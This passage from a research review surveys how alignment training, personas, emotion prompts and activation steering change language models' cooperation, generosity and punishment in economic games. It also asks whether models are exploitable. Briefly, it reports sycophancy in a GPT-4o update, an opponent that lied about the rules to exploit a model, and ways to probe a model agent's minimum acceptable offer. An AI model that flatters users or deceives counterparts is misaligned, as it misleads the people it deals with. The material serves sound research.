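Training also didn't shift behaviour in the same direction in every game. Preference optimisation raised Zephyr's contributions to the public pot from 57% to 91% and cut its donations from 32% to 19%, although in both games a player gives something up so that the group gains more. A general increase or decrease in kindness can't explain both changes.

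### What a longer history does

Liu and colleagues' main finding is that models cooperated less when they could see 40 past rounds instead of 2. Average cooperation across the six two-action games fell by about 1 point in the base models, 8 in the supervised versions and 11 in the optimised versions. Both trained versions became less cooperative in all seven model families, and in six of them the drop was larger than in the base model.

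Supervised fine-tuning adds 6.9 points to the base model's decline, and the later optimisation adds another 2.8. With only seven model families, the first figure is uncertain (its 95% interval ends just below zero), and the second could be due to chance.

The three base models that always cooperate matter less for this result. Their choices don't depend on the game, so a longer record of it can't change them, and this inflates the comparison in their families. The optimised versions' extra loss averages 14 points in those families and 6 in the other four. In InternLM2, the trained versions lost less than the base model.

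Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a player that cooperates less after a defection gives its partner a worse record to respond to. If neither player readily returns to cooperation, one defection can reduce cooperation for the rest of the game. This would be almost the opposite of the hypothesized pattern, since it requires trained models to cooperate less after their partner defects.

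Self-play can't confirm this explanation, because changing the checkpoint changes both players and therefore the history each receives. Trained models might instead handle long prompts worse, as Llama 2 seemed to in Fontana and colleagues' experiment. Testing each checkpoint against a programmed partner that defects on a fixed schedule would distinguish between these explanations.

### Returning an investment

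*Coopshift*'s trust game has one investor and two trustees. The investor either keeps 10 points or invests all of them. In a typical setting, each trustee then holds 15 points and returns either 7 or nothing. All three choose at the same time, and the trustees' choices take effect only if the investor invests.

The trust game could have directly tested whether training strengthens positive reciprocity, but Liu and colleagues average the three players together, which mixes trusting with repaying. They also don't give the game's cooperation rate at each stage across the seven families. Optimised models cooperated 3.9 points less than supervised ones in a single round, and about as much in repeated play.

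The trust game cooperation rates can be calculated for one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, because Liu and colleagues report its average cooperation both over five games and over those five plus the trust game. They followed this family through seven training stages, using slightly different payoffs.

| Stage | All six games, 40 rounds visible | Trust game, single round | Trust game, 40 rounds visible |
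|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54% | 70% | 97% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46% | 34% | 48% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 39% | 24% | 39% |
| Rewards for following instructions | 56% | 61% | 70% |
| Rewards for correct mathematics | 58% | 51% | 74% |
| Rewards for working code | 56% | 53% | 66% |
| Rewards for repairing software | 54% | 50% | 66% |

The fall in the single-round game is too large to come from investors alone. If 70% of all choices were cooperative, the base model's trustees must have returned money at least 55% of the time, even if its investors always invested. After training on human feedback, the overall rate was 24%, so trustees returned money at most 36% of the time, even if investors never invested. In this family, the stages that teach a model to act like an assistant weakened positive reciprocity.

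The next stage reversed much of the decline, even though it rewards a model for obeying explicit constraints on its response, which has no obvious connection with generosity. Two consecutive stages of alignment training pushed the same model in opposite directions, so "alignment training" is too broad a description of the cause.

### Single decisions and long games

An optimised model can look more cooperative than its supervised counterpart in a single decision but less cooperative in a long game. In single-round public goods games, Liu and colleagues' optimised models contributed 8.6 points more often than the supervised ones. Over 200 rounds, the advantage disappeared (−0.8 points). In the volunteer's dilemma, a lead of 2.7 points became a deficit of 7.3, and the shift was in the same direction in all seven families. The public goods result was much less uniform, with two families moving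 the other way.

Teo's public goods experiment compares base and instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models under 360 combinations of settings. Here too, the instruction-tuned models contributed more at the start. The coefficient on the opening contribution is −0.120 for base models relative to instruction-tuned ones. If Teo measures contributions as a fraction of the 20 tokens, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the gap is about 5 tokens.

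Over rounds 6 to 10, the gap was a third smaller. Contributions rose under nearly all settings, but proportionally more in the base models. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the base models would have overtaken the tuned ones, as one might expect from *Coopshift*'s averages.

Teo attributes the higher opening to a cooperative tendency that instruction tuning brings out, but some of the gap may come from the wording of the prompts. The instruction-tuned models were asked to decide how many tokens to contribute. The base models received the same rules followed by an unfinished sentence, "Round 1: participant P1 places", and filled in the number. They were therefore continuing a record of someone else's choices, which is a different task from deciding for themselves.

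Teo's base models of every size also contributed about the same whether the game had no fixed end or lasted exactly ten rounds. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. Together with the flat response to payoffs in *Coopshift*, this suggests that alignment training makes models more responsive to the game's rules, whether or not it makes them more generous.

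### The same past for every model

Liu and colleagues also gave all their checkpoints the same scripted histories and asked for one decision. In one script, which matches the hypothesis exactly, the model has cooperated in every round and nobody else has. In another, everyone cooperates for 20 rounds and then only the model does. If a trained model kept cooperating in these two cases and its base model did not, that would be strong evidence that training weakens negative reciprocity.

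But Liu and colleagues report only averages over 22 conditions, which also include histories of full cooperation or full defection, and no history. A model that always forgives and one that copies its partners could get similar averages.

In the trust game, models cooperated 73.9% of the time when the prompt said that the round was the last and 75.4% when it said that another was very likely. The difference was small at every stage of training. If models repaid trust mainly to encourage future investment, announcing the end should have made a bigger difference. These figures, too, average investors and trustees together.

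In another test, supervised and optimised models made public goods decisions either with or without seeing records of real games between the models. When the prompt described the round as the last, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in the supervised models and 12 in the optimised ones. A payoff maximiser would withhold in the last round regardless of the record. The drop is consistent with retaliation for poor treatment, but the models could instead have been copying the behaviour they saw. Hiding the record also shortens the prompt, and the optimised models varied widely between families.

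### Predicting retaliation in people

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks with each delay, and a person who refuses an offer risks ending up with nothing. The researchers gave each model the game so far and recorded the probability it assigned to the person accepting.

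Base models predicted better than their aligned versions in 213 of 235 comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining. The prompt format explains little of this, since base models still predicted better about five times as often when both versions received the same prompt. In single-round games, however, aligned models predicted better about four times as often as base models. They also predicted better in the first round of the repeated games, before there was anything to retaliate against.

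Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment training teaches models the behavior that people approve of, but makes them worse at predicting behavior that people actually show, such as retaliation. This is the closest evidence for the idea that training weakens a model's grasp of negative reciprocity. But their score is a correlation, which ignores constant errors. If a model overestimated every person's chance of accepting by 20 percentage points, its score would not change. We therefore can't tell from the score whether aligned models expect too little retaliation overall or just predict it at the wrong moments.

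"Normative" also covers two different standards. Shapira and colleagues say alignment favours cooperative and fair responses, yet they find that aligned models' predictions move closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium in single-round games. A shift towards equilibrium would explain why models accept low offers, but it would also make them stop repaying trust.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found the same loss across a much wider range of experiments than games. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioral experiments. They measured how much probability models in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families assigned to each person's response. Instruction-tuned models predicted the responses worse than their base models by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and reasoning models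 by 0.14.

The effects are small, but they appear in nearly every comparison and have grown in newer models. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues rule out the explanation that trained models are merely too sure of people's most common answer, because then their best guesses should be at least as accurate as before alignment training.

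Whether training after pretraining causes this loss depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people's responses better than it had before fine-tuning, even on tasks it hadn't seen.

These prediction scores would fall whether a model punished less than people do or more, as the observers in *Outraged AI* did. A less human-like model is therefore not necessarily more forgiving.

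### Avoiding harm by doing nothing

Training assistants not to cause harm is one proposed cause of their reluctance to punish, because it might make them prefer to do nothing. Psychologists call this general tendency omission bias, in which people judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow by not acting.

Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that language models show a stronger omission bias than people. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds on that study, using 218 paired scenarios instead of 13. In one example, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, he will do it only if the model tells him to. In the second, he will do it unless the model stops him. A model that favors ending the deer's suffering should answer yes to the first and no to the second. A model that answers no to both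 prefers inaction, whatever happens to the deer.

The share of scenarios in which a model chose inaction both times ranged widely:

| Model | Inaction in both versions |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% |

Lee and colleagues chose these scenarios because different moral theories disagree about them, which makes inaction more common. Inaction averaged about 30%, compared with 17% in a random sample of their scenarios. Inaction always means answering "no", so a model that tends to say no would get the same score as one that is averse to acting.

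A few of the models also appear in the game experiments, and their results loosely fit the proposed explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has the weakest omission bias, always punished the ungenerous partner in Li and Shirado's experiment. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which have the strongest, were the two instruction-tuned models that responded weakly to exploitation in Jung and colleagues' experiment. But these are only three models, and they differ in many other ways.

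Omission bias also conflicts with other results. An outside observer can avoid causing harm by not paying to punish, yet GPT-4o almost always punished in that role. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are both actions, so a preference for inaction doesn't predict which one a model will choose. The explanation best fits Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' group game, where an agent who does nothing punishes no one.

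Lee and colleagues' paired design would be a good way to tell omission bias from an aversion to punishing. In one version of a punishment game, a free rider would lose 3 units only if the model stepped in. In the other, the free rider would lose them unless the model stepped in. Each outcome would cost the model the same in both versions. A model that never stepped in would have omission bias, and one that spared the free rider in both versions would be averse to punishing. Giving both versions to each checkpoint of one model family would show whether training is responsible.

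### Agreeableness and imitation

Another possibility is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people and praise them regardless of merit. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too sycophantic. Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, a catalogue of behavioral problems in models, suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback both rewards appearing agreeable and makes models cooperative by default. This is plausible, but *M-CARE* is a weak source for it. Jeong says only one of its 20 cases is a controlled experiment, and that experiment tests how instructions override a model's cooperation, not how the cooperation arose.

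Sycophancy is also directed at the user, who usually isn't the other player, so a sycophantic model should bargain hard on the user's behalf. Llama 3.3 70B did something like this when it offered far less on a human's behalf than on its own.

Nemotron's cooperation in long games fell from 46% to 39% when developers added human feedback, though it would be expected to rise if human feedback were the main cause of forgiving play. But InternLM2, the other model family in *Coopshift* trained with human feedback, became somewhat more cooperative at that stage in most games.

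A simpler explanation is that a model may imitate the patience of its demonstrations when it plays games. Most of the change in how *Coopshift*'s models respond to history arrives with supervised fine-tuning, which fits this explanation. But the supervised models became more sensitive to a long record and, on average, less cooperative, which mostly doesn't fit. Teo's higher opening contributions fit better, because a model might learn to begin politely from demonstrations that rarely show what to do after 30 rounds of bad treatment.

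Neither Liu and colleagues nor Teo examined the demonstrations. Binz and colleagues describe the Olmo family as fully open and reproducible, so researchers could in principle retrain an Olmo model without the most accommodating examples and see whether it punishes more.

### Training models to calculate

Reasoning training might affect both kinds of reciprocity, because a model that learns to find correct answers may treat a game as a problem with a payoff-maximising solution. As this explanation predicts, Li and Shirado's reasoning models cooperated less, and they punished less when they were the victims.

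*Coopshift* contains two cases of reinforcement learning on mathematics, with different results. In DeepSeekMath, the training cut contributions to the public pot from 36% to 4%, volunteering from 46% to 17% and donations from 12% to 6%. In Nemotron, average cooperation over the six games was 56% before the mathematics stage and 58% after it. Nemotron had already been trained on human feedback and on following instructions, which may have made its behavior harder to change. Alternatively, DeepSeekMath's result may come from something else in its training.

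DeepSeekMath's play also fails as a way to earn points. The goal in the prompt was to earn points over a long game with a 99% chance of continuing, and copies that almost never contribute earn far less than copies that do. At the highest return, five players who all contribute earn 4 points each per round, against 1 each if nobody does. The model behaves as if it had worked out the best move for one round and repeated it. The same short-sightedness appears in Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in Jung and colleagues' experiment.

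## How persona, emotion and goal prompts shift each disposition

A one-sentence description of a character can make a generous model stingy, and prompts often change how much a model gives or repays. They have a weaker and less predictable effect on whether it rejects unfair offers. Some prompts raise generosity while lowering punishment.

The directions in which repayment and rejection shift give a clue to what a prompt has changed. A prompt that makes a model care more about fairness should make it repay more and reject more unfair offers. One that makes a model more obliging should raise repayment and lower rejection. One that makes a model selfish should lower both in a one-shot game, since a payoff maximiser returns nothing and accepts any positive offer.

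### Selfish and unselfish trustees

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (since renamed Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024, so its results describe old models. In its trust game, both players start with 12 points, the sender passes on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, and the amount sent is tripled, as usual. The chatbots played first without a persona, then as selfish and unselfish individuals. The researchers compared them with 82 women who had played the same games, counting the roughly 30% who gave least in a separate dictator game as selfish and the roughly 30% who gave most as unselfish.

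The table shows the one-shot game. A few of the figures follow from the percentage differences that the study reports between chatbots and people.

| Player | No persona: sent / returned | Selfish: sent / returned | Unselfish: sent / returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about half / 17% | 49% / 18% | 66% / 20% |
| ChatGPT-4 | about half / 32% | 23% / 7% | 73% / 50% |
| Claude | about half / 23% | 20% / 0% | 87% / 38% |
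| Bard | about half / 27% | 49% / 17% | 66% / 37% |

The returns are shares of everything the trustee holds, including its own 12 points, so they are lower than the return shares in other studies. A sender who passes on 4, 8 or 12 points breaks even when the trustee returns 17%, 22% or 25%, and the two players end with equal points at 33%, 44% or 50%. Without a persona, the chatbots therefore returned enough for a typical sender to gain, but with a selfish persona, ChatGPT-4 and Claude returned so little that the sender lost points.

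Changing the persona affected the amounts sent and returned 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the chatbot. It also made far more difference than the corresponding trait does in people. Selfish and unselfish women returned almost the same share, 18% and 20%, while ChatGPT-4's returns ranged from 7% to 50% across personas. People's generosity to a passive recipient seems to predict little about whether they repay trust, but the chatbots treated "selfish" as a reason not to repay.

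Personas changed how much ChatGPT-4 and Claude gave, but a six-round version of the game shows that they did little to make either chatbot respond to its partner. If a trustee returns little, the sender can send less in the next round, which punishes the trustee but also protects the sender. When the share returned fell by 10 percentage points, human senders cut the next transfer by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 cut it by 0.3 points without a persona, 1.1 as a selfish player and 0.4 as an unselfish one. Claude sent about 2 points more after a worse return, with or without a persona.

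The method probably exaggerates both results. In each query, the chatbot played both sides of 30 one-shot games or five repeated ones. This is closer to writing an account of several games than to making separate decisions, and an account written to include a selfish player is likely to make the selfishness obvious.

### One persona as proposer and responder

The cleanest way to compare the two dispositions would be to give a model one persona and have it play both a trustee and a player who can punish. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of 17 open models in the ultimatum game, although a proposer's fair offer is a weaker sign of kindness than a trustee's repayment.

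The personas describe five levels of the Dark Factor of Personality, a general tendency to put one's own interests first at other people's expense. The level 1 persona values fairness and cooperation above personal gain, the level 3 persona balances its own interests with other people's, and the level 5 persona is ruthless and may even enjoy other people's suffering. Proposers chose between splitting 40 euros equally and keeping 32, and responders decided whether to accept 8 euros out of 40. Each model made about 2,000 decisions per level in each role, half of them at a setting that makes its answers more random.

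| Persona | Proposers who offered an equal split | Responders who rejected 8 of 40 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (fair) | 91% | 31% |
| Level 3 (balanced) | 42% | 8% |
| Level 5 (ruthless) | 17% | 25% |

Between levels 1 and 3, fair offers and rejections both fall, as expected if the persona brings a model closer to a payoff maximiser. Between levels 3 and 5, fair offers keep falling but rejections rise. The rise may be due to the level 5 description, which combines greed with cruelty. Greed alone would lead a responder to accept the 8 euros, but a cruel responder might reject them so that the proposer loses 32.

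Models varied widely around these averages. All 17 made fewer fair offers as the persona became more selfish, though the change was tiny in some. As responders, five models accepted the 8 euros every time at every level, and 11 of the 17 accepted more than half the time at every level. Qwen 2.5 was one of the few models whose punishment clearly depended on the persona, and it rejected more often as the persona became more selfish. In many models, then, the same prompt changed generosity but had little effect on punishment.

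Ferraz and colleagues conclude that models fail to reproduce selfish people's responses to unfair offers, but they contradict themselves about what those responses are. They write in the introduction and discussion that selfish people accept more unfair offers, but in the results section that selfish people reject more. They also report that 81% of people in general accept an offer of a fifth of the money, which is surprising because people in earlier experiments rejected such offers about half the time.

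The contradiction would disappear if Ferraz and colleagues had swapped acceptances and rejections when reading the human data. This is only a guess, and it would mean that people rejected about 81% of these offers, which is also unusual. If it is right, the models, which rejected about 20%, were much more tolerant than people, whereas the paper reports that they were equally tolerant.

### Agreeable and open responders

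A persona can also be kind without being concerned about fairness. Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, gave seven models personas with different levels of agreeableness or openness, two of the "Big Five" personality traits. They set each trait to one of nine levels by putting qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" or "extremely" before a list of adjectives. The models then responded to offers from a proposer with 10 dollars, with 50 runs for each combination of offer and trait level.

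More agreeable personas accepted more offers, as more agreeable people do. More open personas accepted fewer offers in every model, whereas more open people accepted more in the human study that Zakazov and colleagues use for comparison. A model may associate openness with independence or speaking up, which would make a more open persona more likely to object to a bad deal.

Stronger wording, such as "extremely" instead of "very", did not reliably have a stronger effect. Only GPT-4's acceptance changed steadily in one direction as the trait level rose. In the other models, acceptance sometimes moved backwards from one level to the next, as it did for GPT-4o between the two lowest levels of openness.

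The agreeableness result supports the conjecture that making a model nicer also makes it less willing to punish. But in Ferraz and colleagues' experiment, the persona that valued fairness and cooperation made the most fair offers and also rejected the most unfair ones. "Nice" can mean either agreeable or fair, and developers presumably want models to be both, but training for agreeableness should weaken punishment while training for fairness should strengthen it.

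Zakazov and colleagues also simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. More agreeable people tend to give stronger shocks, perhaps because they struggle to refuse the experimenter, but more agreeable models gave weaker ones. GPT-4o's most agreeable teachers all withdrew before 315 volts, the point at which the learner stops answering, while its least agreeable teachers rarely withdrew.

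Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treat agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the teacher is. This would explain why agreeable personas both accept unfair offers and refuse to give shocks, since both choices avoid hurting anybody. Agreeable people, by contrast, seem mainly to avoid conflict with whoever is in front of them.

### Sadness, disgust and anger

Emotions can raise generosity and punishment together. *Sparks of Rationality* found that sadness and disgust made most of its models reject more unfair offers. In the dictator game, sadness also increased giving in the models that reasoned before answering, though the effect was weaker and less consistent in those that didn't. Sadness therefore tended to make reasoning models both more generous and less tolerant of unfairness, which fits a stronger concern for fairness better than a more obliging character. But giving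 money to a stranger isn't the same as repaying trust.

The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. As responders, they faced every whole-dollar offer below half of a sum between 5 and 15 dollars. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was the clearest exception to the increase in rejections, as its rejections rose only slightly or fell. Some prompts also told the responder to maximise its payoff, which should favour accepting every offer. The reported rejection rates average over prompts with and without this instruction, so readers can't tell from them how far the instruction weakens punishment or whether an emotion can override it.

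The researchers induced emotions in two ways. In the first, they prompted the model to pretend to feel an emotion, such as sadness or anger. In the second, the prompt didn't mention emotion, and they instead added a vector to the model's internal activations while it wrote. The vector represents the difference between emotional and neutral text.

The methods differed most clearly in choices between gambles and safe payments. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds, and milder wording made little difference. Adding a fear vector made the model more cautious, but it still responded to the odds. Instructing a model to feel an emotion can therefore exaggerate that emotion's usual effect.

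In short legal cases, anger tended to make models recommend more severe punishment when they reasoned first, but turning reasoning off weakened or even reversed the effect in some models. These recommendations concerned other people, and the models gave up nothing to make them. In *Outraged AI*, asking models to report their feelings increased costly punishment, so a prompt may not need to name an emotion to have this effect.

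### Framing, goals and internal steering

Generosity also depends on whether a model treats a situation as one that calls for sharing. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten open models with a version of the dictator game. The recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps everything, so a selfish dictator offers nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, while Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little or nothing.

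Some of the generous offers may come from confusing this game with the ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified offering 40% partly by pointing out that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. But in this game, Phi 4 would have kept the whole sum if its offer had been refused.

Cook and colleagues also fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the offers. β, as defined earlier, is above 1 for every model they could fit except Llama 4 Maverick. Taken literally, a β above 1 means that a player would destroy its own money just to stop being ahead. The game gave the models no chance to do that, so it's safer to conclude only that the models strongly favoured an equal split.

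The model's role in the prompt could matter more than its character. When Mistral Small 3.1 advised the dictator, it recommended offering about 1%. It offered roughly 16% when the prompt addressed it as the dictator, and 44% when the prompt described two players and asked it to be the first. Llama 4 Scout recommended about 1% as an adviser and offered about 45% under either of the other two prompts.

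Personas based on ordinary people had much less effect. Cook and colleagues took 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, each with an age, occupation, education and short biography. Differences between these personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% of the variation in each of the other models' offers. The other models usually still preferred a fair split but changed their justification. Playing an accountant called Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and explained that fairness and balance suited her professional values.

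This is consistent with the large persona effects in the trust game. There, the chatbots were told to be selfish or unselfish, which is almost telling them what to do. A job title or a home town doesn't specify how such a person would share money, so the model has to infer it.

Cook and colleagues then disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount, or sell at the full market price if the buyer refuses. The payoffs have the same structure as before, but the models moved towards offering nothing, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. The researchers suggest the disguise works partly because the models no longer recall the academic literature on the dictator game. The disguise also removes the social meaning of the choice, since few people would call a trader unfair for charging an institution the market price.

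The last method was to change the models' internal activations. Cook and colleagues compared activations from pairs of prompts that were identical except that one described a "rationally optimizing agent" and the other a "fair and equitable agent". They used the difference as a vector to push the models towards selfishness or fairness. Although the prompts were about currency trading, the vector also worked in the ordinary dictator game, where the selfish push moved offers towards zero and the fair push moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 began to share when the push towards fairness was very strong.

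Dictator games give models no chance to punish anyone, so these experiments show only that models' generosity is easy to change. A useful next step would be to apply the same vector to a responder in the ultimatum game. If a push towards fairness made the responder reject more low offers, generosity and punishment would seem to share an internal source. If it made the responder accept more of them, the vector would look more like a measure of how obliging the model is.

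Telling some models what to aim for can also change how they treat different partners. Jung and colleagues' reminder about long-run payoffs helped Qwen3-8B but barely affected Llama-3.1-8B.

### Disposition or role-play

These results could mean that prompts bring out dispositions a model already has, or that the model is predicting what a described character would do. A disposition should appear without prompting and carry over from one situation to another, whereas role-play should follow the associations of the prompt's words, even where real people with the described trait behave differently.

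Much of the evidence looks like role-play. The chatbots portrayed selfish trustees as far stingier than selfish people are. Openness in the ultimatum game and agreeableness in Milgram's experiment had opposite effects in models and people. Zakazov and colleagues describe their Milgram results as measuring a model's representation of how a teacher with a given personality would behave. Ferraz and colleagues likewise interpret their results as regularities produced by prompts, not genuine motives.

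A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is role-playing. In one example from *Sparks of Rationality*, a prompt told Qwen3-8B to act angry, and the model then had to choose between 20 and 30 dollars. It noted that the user wanted it to pretend, considered how an angry person might react, and answered that it was indifferent because "the anger makes me not care about the choices anymore". When an anger vector replaced the instruction to pretend, the same model took the 30 dollars.

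The vector results are harder to describe as role-play, because nobody asked the model to play a part. They suggest that the model's internal representation of sadness is connected to its choices about fairness. But the model could have learned this connection from text about sad people, so the results don't show that it has its own motive.

A model's behavior without a persona may not be fundamentally different from its behavior with one. *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics*, an early study of GPT-3.5 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cites the view that the "helpful assistant" differs from the characters that users create with prompts. One can also treat the assistant as another character, which developers created through training. If so, the question of what a model is really like underneath may have no useful answer, but we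 can still ask what it does by default and how much it takes to change that.

The hypothesis that models repay kindness but don't punish is about how models behave by default. Persona experiments can't refute it, but they show that many models can punish. Some reject more offers when prompted to value fairness or feel sad, just as GPT-4 punished in Leng and Yuan's games once it learned that the other player belonged to a different group. GPT-3.5 could also act altruistically or selfishly to some extent when given a description of either trait, but it had trouble adapting when its instructions made cooperation depend on what its partner did. A model needs only a general tendency to be generous or selfish, but to reciprocate it must keep track of how others have treated it, which a character description doesn't do for it.

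### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Whether a purchasing agent is tough or only acting tough matters little to a business if the agent behaves consistently throughout a negotiation, but the evidence suggests that it may not. Ferraz and colleagues' most ruthless persona cut the share of offers that were equal to 17%, yet it still accepted a fifth of the money about 75% of the time. An agent with such a prompt might open with aggressive demands and then agree to a poor deal when the other side made the demands.

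Accepting the poor deal is reasonable if the parties will never meet again, since 8 euros is better than nothing. It is a mistake if the business has a better offer elsewhere or if the seller will remember how easily the agent gave in.

Aggressive demands can also lose money. In Ferraz and colleagues' game, a proposer who offers an equal split gets 20 euros, assuming that everyone accepts. One who demands 32 euros needs at least 62.5% of responders to accept to do as well. At an acceptance rate of 81%, the demand earns about 26 euros on average. If the human data are reversed and only 19% accept, it earns about 6 euros. A prompt that describes a ruthless character gives the agent no information about which acceptance rate it faces.

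Some models offer far less when acting for someone else than for themselves, so the role of agent may already make a model tougher than expected. Adding a ruthless persona could push it to make demands that nobody accepts.

A business would probably do better to state the terms it wants than to describe a personality. For example, "Reject any price above 900 dollars, because another supplier will sell at that price" specifies when the agent should walk away. If the prompt is instead "You are an extremely tough negotiator", the agent has to guess what such a person would do, and the experiments give little reason to expect it to guess the same way when it makes an offer as when it receives one.

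## Whether reluctance to punish makes models exploitable

In theory, a partner can exploit any player who accepts low offers or forgives too many defections. But most models that researchers have measured forgive too rarely for this to matter. Agents in shops and marketplaces have lost money mainly for other reasons, such as believing false claims or giving customers whatever they asked for. In the clearest case of an opponent learning to exploit a capable model, the opponent also lied about the rules.

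### Known minimums in the ultimatum game

A player is exploitable if a partner earns more by taking advantage of him than by cooperating. In the ultimatum game, how exploitable a responder is depends on the smallest offer he will accept. A proposer who knows that minimum and cares only about money offers that much and keeps the rest. With 10 units to divide, a responder whose minimum is 1 gets 1, and a responder whose minimum is 4 gets 4. The second responder never has to reject an offer, because the proposer has no reason to go below 4. Rejection costs him money only when a proposer doesn't know his minimum or doesn't believe it.

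A model's minimum acceptable offer is harder to keep secret than a person's, because anyone with access to the model can put the same offer to it hundreds of times before the real negotiation starts. GPT-5 mini's minimum averaged 0.2% of the sum in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, so a proposer who had run such a test could expect to keep about 998 of 1,000 dollars. The test would work less well on Llama 3.3 70B, whose minimum ranged from almost nothing to about half, depending on the sum and the players.

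### Two limits on forgiveness

Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a player always cooperates after his partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after his partner defects. This forgiveness rate, q, is zero for tit-for-tat. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls such strategies reactive because they depend only on the partner's last move.

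With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a long game with no known end, a partner who always cooperates earns 3 points per round. He has two simple ways to try to do better:

- **Defect once, then cooperate again.** He gains 2 points in the first round, because he gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round he gets 3 if the player forgives him and 0 if not, so he loses 3(1 − q) on average. The defection pays if 2 > 3(1 − q), which means that q is above one third.
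- **Defect in every round.** He gets 5 whenever the player forgives him and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. This is more than 3 if q is above one half.

A player who forgives 40% of defections is therefore safe from a partner who always defects, but not from one who defects occasionally. The partner does best by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns (5 + 3q)/2, or 3.1 points per round. Alternating beats permanent defection until the forgiveness rate q reaches 60%.

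These limits are lower in shorter games, because the game may end before the penalty comes. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, a single defection raises the partner's expected total score once q exceeds about 26%. In a known last round, defecting always scores more than cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, and a partner who knows this can take advantage of it once per game, as he could against tit-for-tat.

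The highest forgiveness rate that Affonso measured was 24.1%, so all 25 of his models are below both limits. But the limits assume that the player always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and many models don't. If a player cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and probability q after its partner defects, a single defection gains the partner 1 + p points in that round and loses it 3(p − q) points in the next. The partner therefore gains overall when q exceeds (2p − 1)/3. If p is below one half, this limit is negative, so the partner gains by defecting even if the player never forgives.

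The table shows how many points per round a partner would earn from three simple plans, calculated this way from some of Affonso's measured rates.

| Player | Partner always cooperates | Partner alternates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.78 | 2.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.51 | 2.18 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.06 | 1.95 | 1.20 |
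| GPT-4o Mini | 2.02 | 2.12 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.52 | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| Ministral 14B | 1.45 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1.11 |

By this calculation, a partner gains from defecting at least some of the time against 12 of the 25 models, mainly because these models reciprocate too little cooperation. GPT-5 Mini almost never forgives, but it also almost never cooperates, so a partner who defects against it is mostly protecting themselves. GPT-4o Mini is closer to the easily exploited model that the hypothesis describes, but a partner gains only 0.1 points per round against it by alternating between cooperation and defection. Every model that reciprocated at least 70% of its partner's cooperation forgave too rarely for the partner to gain by defecting.

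These figures are rough because Affonso's rates pool several games with different payoffs, and a model given the whole history may respond to more than the last move.

Some small models punish too little to deter defection. By the condition above, a partner gains from a single defection unless the player's cooperation rate then drops by at least a third. Three of the five models that Jung and colleagues tested against extortionate and generous partners had smaller drops: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think.

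### An opponent trained to exploit

The programmed partners in most experiments don't look for weaknesses. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained an opponent that did. They used reinforcement learning to maximise the earnings of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, run with low reasoning effort.

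The two models played a ten-round game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, both players privately draw rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1. Each player sends one message to the other, then both request coins at the same time. If the requests add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both see the hands and requests before the next round.

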